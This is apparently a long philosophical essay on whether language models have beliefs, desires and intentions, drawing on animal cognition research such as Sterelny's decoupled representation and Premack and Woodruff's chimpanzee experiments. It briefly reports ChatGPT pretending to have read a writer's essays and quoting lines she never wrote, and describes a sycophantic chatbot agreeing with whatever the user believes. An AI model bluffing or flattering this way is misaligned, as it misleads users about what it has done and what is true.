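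Observation can also mislead people about what a chatbot has done. Stone and Stojnić describe a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She gave ChatGPT links to her essays and asked it to help her choose which to send to a literary agent. It praised one as "a stunning piece", claimed to be reading every word, and quoted lines that she hadn't written. It had not retrieved the essays. Anyone who followed the first few exchanges would have said that it had read her work and given her its opinion. Cappelen and Dever can reply, correctly, that people also bluff about books they haven't read, but we discovered this bluff by checking the facts, not by looking at how well the conversation went.

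Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, treat our everyday attributions of mental states as evidence that a system has those states, though further evidence can overturn that conclusion. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's example of a lifelong pen pal. We would assume that the pen pal had a mind without ever meeting him, and it would be arbitrary to change our view only because he turned out to be a machine. Such an assumption could still be wrong, as it was for people fooled by simple chatbots in the 1960s.

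Some critics argue against attributing beliefs and intentions to language models by pointing to their failures, such as being unable to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure counts against an ability only if lacking that ability is the best explanation for the failure. Models receive text in chunks that may be several letters long, so the strawberry mistake has more to do with how they take in text than with how they reason.

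Other critics say that training explains everything a model does, so we don't need to mention beliefs. This argument works only if the two explanations compete and the one from training is better. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt both claims. A person's behaviour can have both a neural and a psychological explanation, and the same may be true of a model's. They also say that "it predicts the next token" is too uninformative, because it would explain a vicious resignation letter just as well as a courteous one, so we can't use it to predict which the model will write.

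*Deflating Deflationism* defends attributing mental states to language models, but only states that demand relatively little, such as belief and desire. Grzankowski and colleagues use Fodor's account of belief as an example, and call a state that meets its conditions an "F-belief". Human belief may involve more, such as self-awareness or emotion, but they think F-belief is still a real kind of mental state. They are much more cautious about attributing consciousness.

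They consider the objection that this makes their view trivial. If "the assistant believes that he needs a reference" means only that the assistant meets Fodor's conditions, then it is true whenever the assistant meets them. They answer that the conditions pick out something real and aren't an arbitrary list. But this leaves a gap between their evidence and their conclusion, because F-belief depends on what is inside a system, and users who say that the assistant "knows" what they need don't know what is inside it. How people use the word can help determine what it means, as the everyday use of "plant" helps biologists decide which group of organisms to study, but it can't establish that this particular assistant has the right internal state.

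Eric Schwitzgebel puts much less weight on internal structure. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), he argues that to believe something is to fit a familiar profile of dispositions well enough, including dispositions to have certain conscious experiences as well as to act and reason in certain ways. Someone who believes that the user needs a reference will tend to advise caution, to infer that he shouldn't insult his manager, and to feel surprised on hearing that he is emigrating. An assistant with no feelings could have the dispositions to act and reason but not the disposition to feel surprised. Since the account requires only a good enough fit, one could extend it to machines and attribute beliefs to them based on how they act and reason, without first finding out whether they are conscious. A critic who thinks that felt surprise and confidence are essential to belief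 will say that without them only an imitation of belief is left. Schwitzgebel's account also allows for cases in between, where it is neither quite right to say that someone believes something nor quite right to deny it, and the assistant may well be one of these.

### The text predictor and the assistant

Murray Shanahan, in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2024), warns against conflating a bare language model with the systems that developers build on top of it. A bare model may assign a high probability to "Burundi" after "the country to the south of Rwanda is", but this isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Similarly, a high probability for "grateful" in a resignation letter is not a belief about the user or his employer. Shanahan is more open to using words like "belief" for larger systems that can check their claims against the world and correct themselves.

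His distinction shows that predicting likely words doesn't by itself imply belief, but it doesn't show that a bare model has no beliefs. To find the likely words for the retiring engineer's letter, a model may have to represent what she wants. Describing the model's output as a list of probabilities leaves open how it arrived at them, so concluding from that description alone that it has no beliefs would commit what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. If there is a belief, it could belong to the model, the assistant or a single conversation, and how to test it for consistency depends heavily on which.

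Goldstein and Levinstein draw another argument for scepticism from the work of the philosopher Grace Helton. She argues that a belief is something we ought to revise when we have strong evidence against it, and that we ought to do something only if we can. Developers normally fix a model's weights before users talk to it, so it might seem unable to revise anything, and therefore to have no beliefs. But the assistant can adapt within a conversation. If the user explains that he is emigrating and will never need a reference, it may cut the line of thanks from the next draft. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models could have short-lived beliefs, active at a given moment, even if what the weights store never changes. They note that people forget many of their beliefs too.

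They find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but only inconclusive evidence that they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Models act mostly by producing text, but this is no great obstacle, because a person who could only write messages could still want things. In studies of the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse and leave both with nothing, an earlier version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously played the recipient. Programming assistants provide better evidence, because they break a large task into smaller ones, write and test code, and try again when something fails.

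Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications: users give these agents their goals, each session normally starts without any memory of the last, and the agents' behaviour may result from a patchwork of competing influences rather than a coherent set of desires. The first seems the least serious, because a solicitor who drafts a letter on a client's instructions can still want it to be good. The patchwork is more worrying because it would help explain why models are so sensitive to wording. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this sensitivity potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If the assistant wrote a courteous letter when the user asked for a "resignation letter" but an abusive one when he asked for a "notice to quit", it would be hard to maintain that the same belief about what he needed guided both.

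They think representationalists have the easier task, because researchers can examine everything that happens inside a model. But instability is a problem for this view too. If an internal state represents the user's need for a reference but influences the letter under only one wording of the request, it may not affect the model's behavior enough to count as a belief.

### Quasi-beliefs

David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), uses the term "quasi-belief" to discuss these systems without settling whether they have beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. The assistant can therefore quasi-believe that the user needs a reference and quasi-want to help him get one. Interpretationists will say that these are a belief and a desire. Representationalists can accept the quasi-belief and wait for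 evidence about the mechanism, and people who think that belief requires consciousness can accept it too.

The term "quasi-belief" is useful for describing experiments, because researchers can test whether a quasi-belief predicts behaviour without agreeing on a philosophical theory. But it leaves most of the original question open. Block's machine would have quasi-beliefs for an hour, so the term doesn't distinguish a table of stored answers from a system that works out what the user wants. We also can't use it to determine whether the assistant lies when it reassures the user that his manager will take the letter well, because a lie requires a real belief. Even the claim that the assistant has quasi-beliefs needs evidence, since it has few of them if no consistent set of beliefs and desires fits what it does.

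### What an intention would add

Most of these arguments treat belief, desire and intention together, but someone can believe that a user wants a courteous letter without intending anything. Inferring the user's intention doesn't by itself give a model the commitment, stability or means-end planning that Bratman considers marks of intention.

The user has committed himself to leaving on 30 June, but a colleague who overhears him on the phone can infer this without having any plans for that day. An intention should also be stable enough to survive passing doubts, whereas a good tracker of the user's intentions should register the change at once if he decides to stay. Means-end reasoning comes closest to showing that the assistant has an intention of its own, because working out that the user wants a reference, and therefore needs his manager's goodwill, is reasoning about means. But the reasoning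 concerns the user's ends. It becomes part of an intention of the assistant's only if the assistant then takes steps of its own, such as asking for a missing date because the letter can't go out without it.

Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots commit themselves to anything. Bratman holds that an intention closes off some options, so a person who has settled on a plan may miss a better one. Training with a reward model instead pushes a chatbot towards whichever output would score best, and Stone and Stojnić see no clear reason to think that choosing this way involves commitment to any particular outcome.

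Their argument shows that the training method doesn't guarantee commitment, but not that it prevents commitment. The reward model is used mainly during training, and normally not in the finished assistant's conversations. Raters also tend to dislike a letter that begins politely and ends in abuse, so training for high scores may favour systems that stick to a plan. Evidence of planning inside the models would help show whether it does.

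In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds describe a test in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. When he gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its answers. But if he has the chatbot generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that also fits. A person who played this way would not have chosen an object at the start. Similarly, the assistant could claim to have decided on a closing line for the letter without having done so.

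Goldstein and Levinstein note that programming assistants often list the steps they will take and then follow them. Once the list is part of the conversation, it can influence everything the assistant writes afterwards. Suppose the assistant writes that it will keep the letter courteous, get the leaving date and mention the handover. If it still does all this after the user has lost his temper twice, it shows some commitment and stability. If it asks for the date in order to finish the letter, it also shows means-end planning. One could test whether the list guides its behaviour by changing an item and seeing whether the letter changes too.

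### Intending to communicate

In *What Are Large Language Models Doing?* (2024), Keith Frankish raises a puzzle about a narrower motive, the desire to communicate. Neither denying that the assistant has this desire nor granting it is very plausible. When the assistant tells the user that his letter needs a date, it seems to be trying to inform him. If we deny that it wants to communicate, it is hard to explain why its replies are so relevant and why it so readily clarifies them when he misunderstands. But if we grant the desire, we seem to be crediting a text program with wanting him to know things, and perhaps with caring what happens to him.

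Frankish proposes that the model is playing a "chat game", in which its only real motive is to make suitable moves in a conversation. It can make an assertion or give advice as a move, much as an improvising actor can comfort a widow on stage without wanting to comfort anybody. On this view, the assistant writes a courteous letter because that is a good move after the user's angry message, and it has no further wish for the user to get a reference.

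This explains why the replies are relevant while assuming far fewer desires. However, playing the chat game becomes harder to distinguish from helping as the tasks get more demanding. A programming assistant that keeps repairing code until the tests pass is doing more than keeping up its side of a conversation. The two should differ when a reply that reads well would be useless to the user. For example, if an assistant couldn't find out the notice period in a user's contract, one that was playing the chat game might settle for a plausible guess, while one that wanted to help would ask the user to check.

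Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* that what language models write is meaningless, because words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and language models don't plausibly have these intentions.

The first premise has considerable support in the philosophy of language. Stone and Stojnić illustrate it with the sentence "He noticed a weird racket in the closet." English has two words spelled "racket", one for the noise and one for the sports equipment. According to the philosopher David Kaplan, the speaker's intention determines which word was used. Many philosophers think the speaker's intention also determines what "that" and "there" refer to. If these views are right and the assistant has no intentions, there is no fact about which words it produced, let alone what they mean. The user's letter would only look like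 a letter until he or someone else used it to say something.

One argument for the second premise is that training rewards particular texts, which need not consistently express one proposition rather than another. Asked "Which is right, P or Q? I think it's P", a sycophantic chatbot may answer "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right, because the word "yes" scores well. A reward model also reflects what raters preferred on average, not what a particular user thinks. And on the philosopher Paul Grice's influential account, a communicative intention involves more than wanting to change someone's mind, because the speaker must intend to change it partly by getting the listener to recognise that intention.

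Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably lack such intentions, but they reject the first premise. In one of their examples, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to remind her child about a school test, but accidentally sends the message to a nurse. The nurse carries out a medical test at four and can fairly say that he followed instructions. Anyone could recover a meaning from the message, although the doctor had something else in mind. Stone and Stojnić conclude that the conventions of a language can give a sentence a meaning that the speaker didn't intend.

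Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the doctor did intend to write English and to communicate with somebody. Her mistake shows that meaning can differ from what a speaker has in mind, but not that there can be meaning with no intention at all. The photocopier example gives some support to that further claim, since the copied page can be about Shakespeare without anybody intending anything.

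Lederman and Mahowald reason in the opposite direction, from reference to intention. They accept the standard view that introducing a name requires an intention, but they assume that "Marion Starlight" refers to someone, so they count the name as evidence that the model has intentions. Their argument is only as convincing as the assumption that the name refers, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny.

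If Stone and Stojnić are right, the assistant's statement "You want to leave on good terms" can be meaningful English, and true, without expressing anything the assistant believes. The user can learn something from it either way. To find out whether it expresses a belief, he would have to look at what else the assistant does.

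## Decoupled representation as a condition for belief

A representationalist has to say what an internal state must do, besides carry information about the user, to count as a belief. Kim Sterelny answers this in *Thought in a Hostile World* by describing how belief-like states could have evolved from much simpler ways of controlling behaviour. He wrote about animals, but the same steps help classify what might be happening inside an assistant.

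### From one cue to a belief-like state

Sterelny calls a mechanism that maps one cue directly to one response a detection system. *Decoupled Representation* (2005), a blog post about his book, illustrates this strict connection between stimulus and response with an ant that carries a dead nestmate out of the nest when it detects oleic acid on the decaying corpse. *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) repeats another example from the book, a cockroach that runs when its sensory hairs register a gust of air like the one a striking toad would make. Spurrett isn't sure that any real animal is quite so simple, but he finds the idealisation useful.

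Detection systems take few resources to build and run, but they are easy to fool. Fireflies find mates by approaching the flash pattern of their own species, and some predators lure them by copying that pattern. Sterelny calls an environment transparent if simple cues reliably go with the things that matter to an animal, and translucent if the connection is more complicated. He calls it hostile if other living things cause the confusion because they benefit from it, as the firefly's predators do. He expects more elaborate mechanisms to evolve in translucent and hostile environments, provided that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

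One such improvement is robust tracking, which uses several cues to follow one feature of the world. Cuckoos lay their eggs in reed warblers' nests, and a warbler that relied on a single cue might throw out its own egg. Sterelny suggests that warblers take account of an egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether they have recently seen a cuckoo nearby. Robust tracking of this kind still falls far short of belief, because the warbler uses all the cues for one decision, whether to reject the egg.

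Another improvement is response breadth. A vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight or become more alert, depending on the circumstances. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, takes this example from Sterelny's book and questions what it shows.

Sterelny says that an animal with both improvements has decoupled representations, which track something in the world but don't have "the function of controlling particular behaviors". He calls them belief-like because human beliefs work in much the same way. The user's belief that his notice period is four weeks doesn't make him do anything in particular, but it helps him to date his letter, book a holiday and answer his sister's questions. Sterelny calls true beliefs "fuel for success" in many different actions.

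According to Papineau, Sterelny conjectures that decoupled representations may have emerged only when great apes began to keep track of what others had in mind. An assistant has a similar problem with its users. A user who calls his manager an idiot in a message may want to end the relationship or may regret the message by morning, so the insult is an ambiguous, or "translucent", cue to what he wants. If he lies about who he is to get the assistant's help, the environment is also hostile.

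A state with many uses also needs to be accurate in a way that a detection system doesn't. Suppose a cockroach loses 1 unit of energy by running from a harmless gust and the equivalent of 100 by failing to run from a toad. A nervous cockroach never misses a toad but runs from half of the harmless gusts. A calm one runs from only a tenth of them but misses a fifth of the toads. If one gust in ten comes from a toad, the nervous cockroach is wrong 45% of the time and the calm one 11%. But the nervous one loses an average of 0.45 units per gust and the calm one 2.09, so selection would favour the nervous one even though it makes more mistakes.

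Sterelny thinks this advantage disappears once a state guides many kinds of behaviour, because an error that does little harm for one purpose may do serious harm for another. *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* checks his reasoning with models from evolutionary biology and finds that he overlooks base rates in his claim about single-response mechanisms. In the cockroach example, if only one gust in a thousand came from a toad, the calm cockroach would lose 0.12 units per gust and the nervous one 0.50. But the paper vindicates his claim about decoupled states, given an adequate model and a suitable definition of reliability.

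An assistant that makes every resignation letter polite is like the nervous cockroach, because unnecessary courtesy usually does little harm, while an insult can lose someone a reference. The same bias would do more harm if the assistant had to predict what the retiring engineer will write next, because she doesn't want to thank anybody.

### Representations that describe and direct

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Ruth Millikan (1995) reaches a similar distinction by asking what a representation is for. She starts with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. If a shopping list doesn't match what is in the bag, the bag is wrong, but if an inventory doesn't match, the list is wrong. She thinks that desires direct, like a shopping list, and beliefs describe, like an inventory.

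Some representations describe and direct at once. When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks to it. The call describes a fact (there is food here) and directs an action (come and eat). The chicks come without first forming a belief about where the food is, combining it with a desire to eat, and inferring that they should go there. Millikan names such representations after the pushmi-pullyu, an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways. She considers them more primitive than beliefs and desires. An animal can use a pure description only if it can also represent goals and work out what to do from the two together.

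Millikan's example of honey bees shows that even an elaborate internal state can fall short of belief. A bee's dance indicates where nectar is, and there is evidence that other bees respond by marking the place on a kind of mental map. But if a bee only ever uses the mark to fly to that place, Millikan counts the mark as a pushmi-pullyu representation too. An assistant's internal state could likewise carry detailed information about a user and still be used for only one thing.

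Millikan thinks that people still have these representations. She suggests that human intentions are among them, because the user's intention to leave on 30 June both gets him to leave and lets him plan July on the assumption that he will be free. A fully developed mind can therefore have states that aren't purely descriptive, so decoupling is at most a condition for belief, not for having a mind.

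In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga objects that Millikan's distinction doesn't fit well with theories that derive a state's content from its function. He argues that if simple representations both describe and direct, these theories imply that all representations do. In *Pushmi-pullyu Representations and Mindreading in Chimpanzees*, Danón separates "pure" cases from more complex ones that let an animal respond more flexibly. If she is right, there are probably cases between the hen's call and a belief, and an assistant's states could be among them.

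### A score and a state with several uses

Suppose a reward model gives the courteous resignation letter a score of 2.1 and the abusive one 0.9. Developers commonly turn two such scores into a prediction with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which only the difference between them matters:

P(a rater prefers the courteous letter) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.1 − 0.9)) = 1 / (1 + e^−1.2) ≈ 0.77

The reward model therefore predicts that about 77% of raters would choose the courteous letter. Scores of 12.1 and 10.9 would give the same prediction.

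The score's only use is to rank the letter against other answers. It is a little like the hen's call, because it both indicates how much raters would like an answer and, in training, pushes the assistant towards answers they would like. Nobody could work out from the number 2.1 that the user needs a reference, or guess from it what he will write next.

But a single output doesn't prove that the states inside the reward model have a single use. A judge at a diving competition also gives only a number, though she has many beliefs about the dive. Developers usually make a reward model by changing the last part of a language model so that it produces one number instead of a probability for every token. To score letters well, the reward model may need a state that represents that this user wants to keep a reference. That state could raise the scores of a courteous letter and of a reply that suggests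 waiting a day, and lower the score of a reply that suggests copying in the head of personnel.

An assistant gives an observer more to go on. If it has a state that means "this user wants to keep a reference", that state could:

- make the tone of the letter courteous;
- lead the assistant to ask whether he has already agreed on a reference with anyone;
- lead it to forecast that he will next ask how to request one;
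- affect its advice to his employer, who gives it the same facts and asks how to get him to finish the handover.

However, all four behaviours could occur without one state producing them all. Papineau points out that an animal may use a tree for shade by responding to its shadow and for food by responding to its fruit. Frogs seem to work like this. They use different visual information to catch prey, avoid obstacles and jump away from threats, and damage to the visual system can remove one of these abilities and leave the others. The assistant could similarly have one mechanism that makes letters polite and another that produces standard advice for employers. If a single state is responsible, altering it should change all four behaviours.

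### Whether producing text is one response or many

A critic could reply that the assistant has only one response, because the model's only output is a set of probabilities for the next token. If so, no language model could have response breadth, and therefore none could have a decoupled representation as Sterelny defines it.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that text offers a rich enough range of alternatives to count as a full set of actions. They compare a model to a person who can only write messages. They add that some language models now control more than text. In Google's PaLM-E, for example, a model connected to a robotic limb can pick out a bag of crisps from a counter when someone asks.

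Everything the user does involves contracting muscles, so the critic's way of counting would also leave people with only one response. We count typing a letter and clearing a desk as different actions because they have different results and purposes, and we can count an assistant's outputs the same way. A question that gets the user to supply a date does something different from a forecast that his employer relies on, although both consist of tokens.

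The assistant has response breadth only if the same information helps it do different kinds of things. Producing many different strings of words is not enough, because a program that prints the temperature can produce hundreds of different sentences that all do the same job, just as the reward model can produce many different scores.

### Changing the goal

Even different kinds of response may not be enough to show that a representation is decoupled. Papineau thinks the vervet monkey's reactions could merely show that it makes finer distinctions than "martial eagle". It might have one state for an eagle far away and another for an eagle about to strike, each triggering its own response. Sterelny notes this problem in a footnote and answers that the general state "martial eagle" is still not tied to any one response. Papineau accepts this but prefers a different criterion, that the same representation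 leads to different behaviour when it combines with different motivations. For example, an animal that recognises a fruit tree will shelter under it when hot and climb it when hungry.

The criterion comes from the role that belief ordinarily plays. In Stalnaker's definition, what a belief leads someone to do depends on what she wants. To test whether a state plays this role, we can hold it fixed, change the goal, and see whether behaviour changes as it should if the state is a belief. It also helps to compare a second user, here one who is emigrating and will never need a reference.

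| Goal given to the assistant | The user wants to keep a reference | The user is emigrating and needs no reference |
|---|---|---|
| Write the letter that will serve him best | Courteous, with a line of thanks | As blunt as he likes |
| Forecast his next message | He asks how to request a reference | He asks about his final pay |
| Help his employer get him to finish the handover | Offer to write a reference promptly | Offer to pay him for extra days |
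| Write a villain who tries to frighten him into staying | The villain threatens a bad reference | The villain threatens to hold back his pay |

The rule that resignation letters come out polite predicts only one of these eight results, while an observer who attributes a belief about what the user wants can predict roughly all of them from that belief and the goal. The villain is a useful case because he uses the information against the user, so a general tendency to be nice would not produce his threat. But a refusal to write the threat would not count against the belief, since the assistant's training may discourage threats.

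Animals can pass a simple version of this test. Papineau describes two ways in which a rat might learn to press a lever for food when a bell rings. A rat that has only associated the bell with pressing will press whether or not it is hungry, while one that has also learned that pressing produces food will press only when it is hungry. This second rat might also learn to pull a chain for water when it hears the same bell while thirsty. Papineau would then count its representation of the bell as decoupled. He doesn't think this requires sophisticated reasoning.

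A sceptic could explain the second rat's behaviour by two habits, one triggered by the bell and hunger, the other by the bell and thirst. A language model could have many such habits, because its training data contain advice to people leaving jobs, advice to their employers, and stories about villains. A test therefore works best with goals that training is unlikely to have paired with the information. A stored habit would be a much less plausible explanation if the assistant could draw on the user's wish for a reference when setting a fair price for a card game in which players bet on his next message.

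Another difficulty is that changing the request may also change the state. When the employer asks for advice, the assistant may infer something new about the user, or process the same facts differently. Researchers can keep the evidence about the user the same from the outside, but they have to look inside the model to check that the state is the same.

### Passing too easily

The definition of decoupling may be too weak. Christensen (2010), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, argues that it fails to capture belief-like representation and that decoupled representation, properly understood, is "ubiquitous among multicellular animals". If he is right, showing that an assistant has decoupled representations would show only that it shares a trait with a huge range of animals, including many that few people would say have beliefs.

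Walmsley's (2022) thesis defends Sterelny's account, arguing that the evidence from biology doesn't require a major revision of it. But Walmsley concedes that the account explains little about the gradual transition from simple to complex control, and that the boundary between input and output is sometimes less distinct than the account implies. Both limitations make it harder to say exactly when an animal or a machine has crossed the line into decoupled representation, even if such a line exists.

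A different problem is that people can use a representation for many purposes without believing it. Suppose the user asks the assistant to help with a short story in which a clerk named Tom is about to resign and needs a reference. The idea that Tom needs a reference could affect the tone of his letter, the questions the assistant asks about the plot, its forecast of what Tom will do next and the advice it writes for Tom's employer. It could also combine with different goals, depending on whether the author wants a comedy or a tragedy. The assistant could pass every part of the test without believing that Tom exists.

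Suppositions work the same way. If the user says "suppose my manager is about to promote me", the assistant can infer the consequences for his letter, salary and colleagues. We would normally say it believes only that these consequences would follow if he were about to be promoted.

Belief seems to differ from representing a story or supposition in that it should still guide the assistant after the story or supposition ends. If the user finishes the story and asks for help with his own letter, the assistant should stop taking Tom's need for a reference into account but keep using what it believes about the user. Evidence should also affect the two differently. If the user mentions that he has found a job abroad, the assistant should revise its view of what he needs but has no reason to change what Tom needs. In a footnote, Goldstein and Levinstein consider a similar requirement, that a model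 mark sentences internally as true or false and use these marks in deciding what to write, but they have no settled view on whether belief requires this.

This complicates any test in which researchers tell the assistant about a user, because the assistant may give the same answers whether it treats the user as a real person, a character in an exercise, or something in between.

### Where the goals come from

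A change-of-goal test assumes that the system has something that functions as a goal. Sterelny doubts that even people's preferences correspond closely to states in their heads. He thinks that an animal's internal environment tends to be transparent, since no part of its body benefits from sending false signals to another. Signals such as thirst should therefore be reliable, and a fixed ranking of drives can often determine what the animal does next. He reserves the word "preference" for motivation based on representations of the outside world, which he associates with the ability to reason about means and ends. He thinks this kind of motivation is found mainly in humans and their close relatives, and is incomplete even in them.

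Spurrett accepts most of Sterelny's account of belief but rejects this contrast. Internal signals can be misleading even when nothing is trying to deceive the animal. Artificial sweeteners, for example, set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. Even an accurate signal may not settle what to do. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer, and each option has its own drawbacks and risks. Spurrett therefore thinks that animals can benefit from a general sensitivity to how rewarding different actions are. In his view, this sensitivity is more central to desire than means-end reasoning is, because wanting something more is mainly a matter of being more strongly moved to pursue it.

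Papineau also finds the line between drives and preferences less clear than Sterelny does. The male sex drive, for instance, aims at a change in the outside world as well as in the animal's own hormones.

For a language model, the dispute affects how much we can conclude from the test. An instruction such as "help his employer" can stand in for a goal whichever side is right. But it may be only another cue that leads the model to write in the style of advice to employers. To count as a goal even on Spurrett's modest view, the instruction would have to make the assistant rank possible replies by how well they would get the handover finished. Researchers could check this by adding a new obstacle, such as a company rule against giving references, and seeing whether the assistant looks for another way to reach the same result.

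If Sterelny is right, a creature can have belief-like states without having much that counts as desire, so an assistant that takes its goals from users might still have belief-like states about those users. Under Stalnaker's definitions, it would not have full beliefs unless it had some desires of its own.

### Necessary, sufficient or evidence

Decoupling in Papineau's sense is close to necessary for belief, at least if belief is to keep its ordinary role in explaining behaviour. If a state leads to the same response whatever the system's goals are, the cue alone explains the response, and mentioning a belief adds nothing. The system doesn't need a wide range of actual responses. *Decoupled Representation* points out that an animal might use long-term memory and decoupled representation just to choose between two options. A paralysed man who can only blink for "yes" or "no" can have as many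 beliefs as anyone else, and his blinks will change with what he wants.

Decoupling isn't sufficient for belief, because suppositions and fictions are decoupled too. A representation can also affect many responses in a system that can't work out what it implies for a new goal. For example, a field in a company database that records that a customer prefers letters to phone calls may affect how the company sends bills, answers complaints and advertises. But programmers connected the field to each of these tasks separately, and it would have no effect on a new task until they connected it to that one too.

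Passing a change-of-goal test is evidence that a language model has beliefs. The evidence is stronger if the goals are unlike anything in training, if one internal state causes all the behaviour, and if the assistant keeps its representations of real users separate from those of characters like Tom. Interpretationists also have a reason to use this test, because once the goal changes, attributing a belief to the assistant predicts much more than a rule about polite letters does.

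## Experiments on predicting what someone wants, in apes and language models

For almost fifty years, psychologists have tried to find out whether an animal can work out what somebody wants or only reacts to familiar scenes. Tests of language models face many of the same difficulties. Premack and Woodruff (1978) started this research with Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. They said that an individual has a "theory of mind" if it attributes mental states to itself and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and attributing them helps predict what others will do.

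### Sarah's photographs

Sarah watched four videos of a man in a cage who was trying to reach bananas. In one video they hung out of reach from the ceiling. In the others they lay outside the bars, and in two of these a box blocked his arm, once with heavy cement blocks on it. Her trainer paused each video at the end, gave her two photographs and left the room so that he couldn't give away the answer. One photograph showed the man doing something that would solve his problem, such as stepping onto a box. Sarah put her choice beside the television and rang a bell to call the trainer back.

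She saw each video six times and chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Random guessing would do that well only about once in 7,000 attempts. All three errors came from the video with the cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff suspect that chimpanzees don't see why anyone would unload a box before moving it, because they are strong enough to move it full.

They then tried problems that had nothing to do with food. A man struggled to get out of a locked cage, shivered beside a heater that had gone out, tried to play an unplugged record player, or held a hose that wasn't attached to a tap. Sarah chose the right photograph for all four problems (a key, a burning twist of paper, a plugged-in cord and an attached hose). She made one mistake in eight when she had to choose between intact, twisted and broken keys, and between similar versions of the other objects.

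Premack and Woodruff considered several explanations that don't involve a theory of mind. Sarah probably wasn't just picking the photograph that looked most like the video, because every banana scene contained the same objects, and a key looks nothing like a man rattling the bars of a cage. But she might have been completing a familiar sequence, since she had watched her trainers light heaters and plug in record players for years. Premack and Woodruff admit that they couldn't convincingly rule this out. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* raises the same doubt, that a single language-trained ape might just have associated doors with keys. Such an association would be like a language model following the rule that resignation letters are polite.

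She might also have chosen what she would do in the man's place. To test this, Premack and Woodruff filmed two actors, her favourite trainer, Keith, and a man they call Bill, whom she didn't seem to like. For each video she could choose a photograph of a good outcome or a bad one, such as the actor lying on the floor under the cement blocks. She chose the good outcome on all eight trials for Keith, but on only two of eight for Bill. If she had been choosing what she would do herself, it shouldn't have mattered who the actor was.

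This result makes her earlier score harder to interpret, because she may have been choosing what she wanted to happen to the man rather than predicting what he would do. Premack and Woodruff say that their tests don't distinguish between these. She still seems to have used information about what the actor was trying to do. In a later round with Bill, her options included two bad outcomes that she had liked about equally in the past, only one of which was relevant to his problem. She chose a bad outcome in ten of twelve trials, and in nine of those ten she chose the relevant one. If she used the same information to help Keith and to thwart Bill, it combined with different motivations, as Papineau requires of a decoupled representation. This is only weak evidence, because it comes from a few trials on one animal.

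### Why experimenters turned to false beliefs

Call and Tomasello (2008) point out that the original experiment was about understanding goals. Premack and Woodruff expected apes and children to infer what others want before they could infer what others know. They tried to test for this second ability by showing Sarah an adult and a four-year-old girl facing the same six tasks. Sarah chose the correct solution five times for each. She may not have distinguished what an adult knows from what a child knows, but children of that age proved able to do all six tasks, so her answers may have been right.

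Dennett and other philosophers who commented on the paper pointed out a more general problem, which is that one individual can predict another's actions without considering what the other believes (Bloom and German 2000). If the man wants a banana and knows it is in the box, Sarah can predict that he will go to the box because that is where the banana is. She doesn't have to consider what he believes, because his belief and the facts lead to the same prediction.

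The two predictions differ only when the belief is false. In *Beliefs about beliefs* (1978), his commentary on the paper, Dennett described young children at a Punch and Judy show. Punch is about to throw a box off a cliff and thinks Judy is inside, but she climbed out while his back was turned. The children squeal with delight because they know what he thinks and that he is wrong.

Psychologists turned this idea into a standard test. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes a version in which a doll named Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. The experimenter asks a child where Sally will think the marble is. Most children under about four say the box, where it really is, and older children usually say the basket.

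The same test works for the user who is resigning. Suppose he believes his notice period is four weeks, but his contract, which the assistant has read, requires eight. If someone asks the assistant when the user expects to be free, the correct answer is still 30 June. An assistant that gave the later date would be answering from the contract rather than from his belief. For the same reason, a test in which users are never mistaken can't show that a model represents their beliefs, though it may still show that the model represents what they want.

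Bloom and German argue that passing a false-belief test takes more than a theory of mind, so a child can fail for other reasons, such as finding the story hard to follow. For many years apes seemed to fail these tests too, but some now pass versions that don't rely on language. In an experiment discussed by Bugnyar (2017) in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, Krupenye and colleagues tracked where apes looked and found that they looked in advance at the place where a person would mistakenly search. Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017), in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, found that apes as a group also took account of false beliefs when they had a chance to help someone.

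### Reading minds and reading behaviour

An ape could pass even a false-belief test without attributing beliefs to anyone. In the test, it sees a man leave after watching an object go under a box. A mind reader would infer that he believes the object is there, and expect him to go back to that box. But an ape with the rule "people return to where they last saw a thing" would expect the same. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk pressed this objection, which philosophers call the logical problem. If one animal predicts behaviour by inferring a mental state from what it observes, another could make the same prediction directly from the observation, and both would behave the same way in the test.

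*On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* calls this kind of explanation "smart behaviour reading". In one experiment it describes, a low-ranking chimpanzee preferred to approach hidden food when a dominant rival hadn't seen anyone hide it. The low-ranking chimpanzee may have known what its rival knew, or it may have learned that dominant chimpanzees go for food they were facing when someone put it down.

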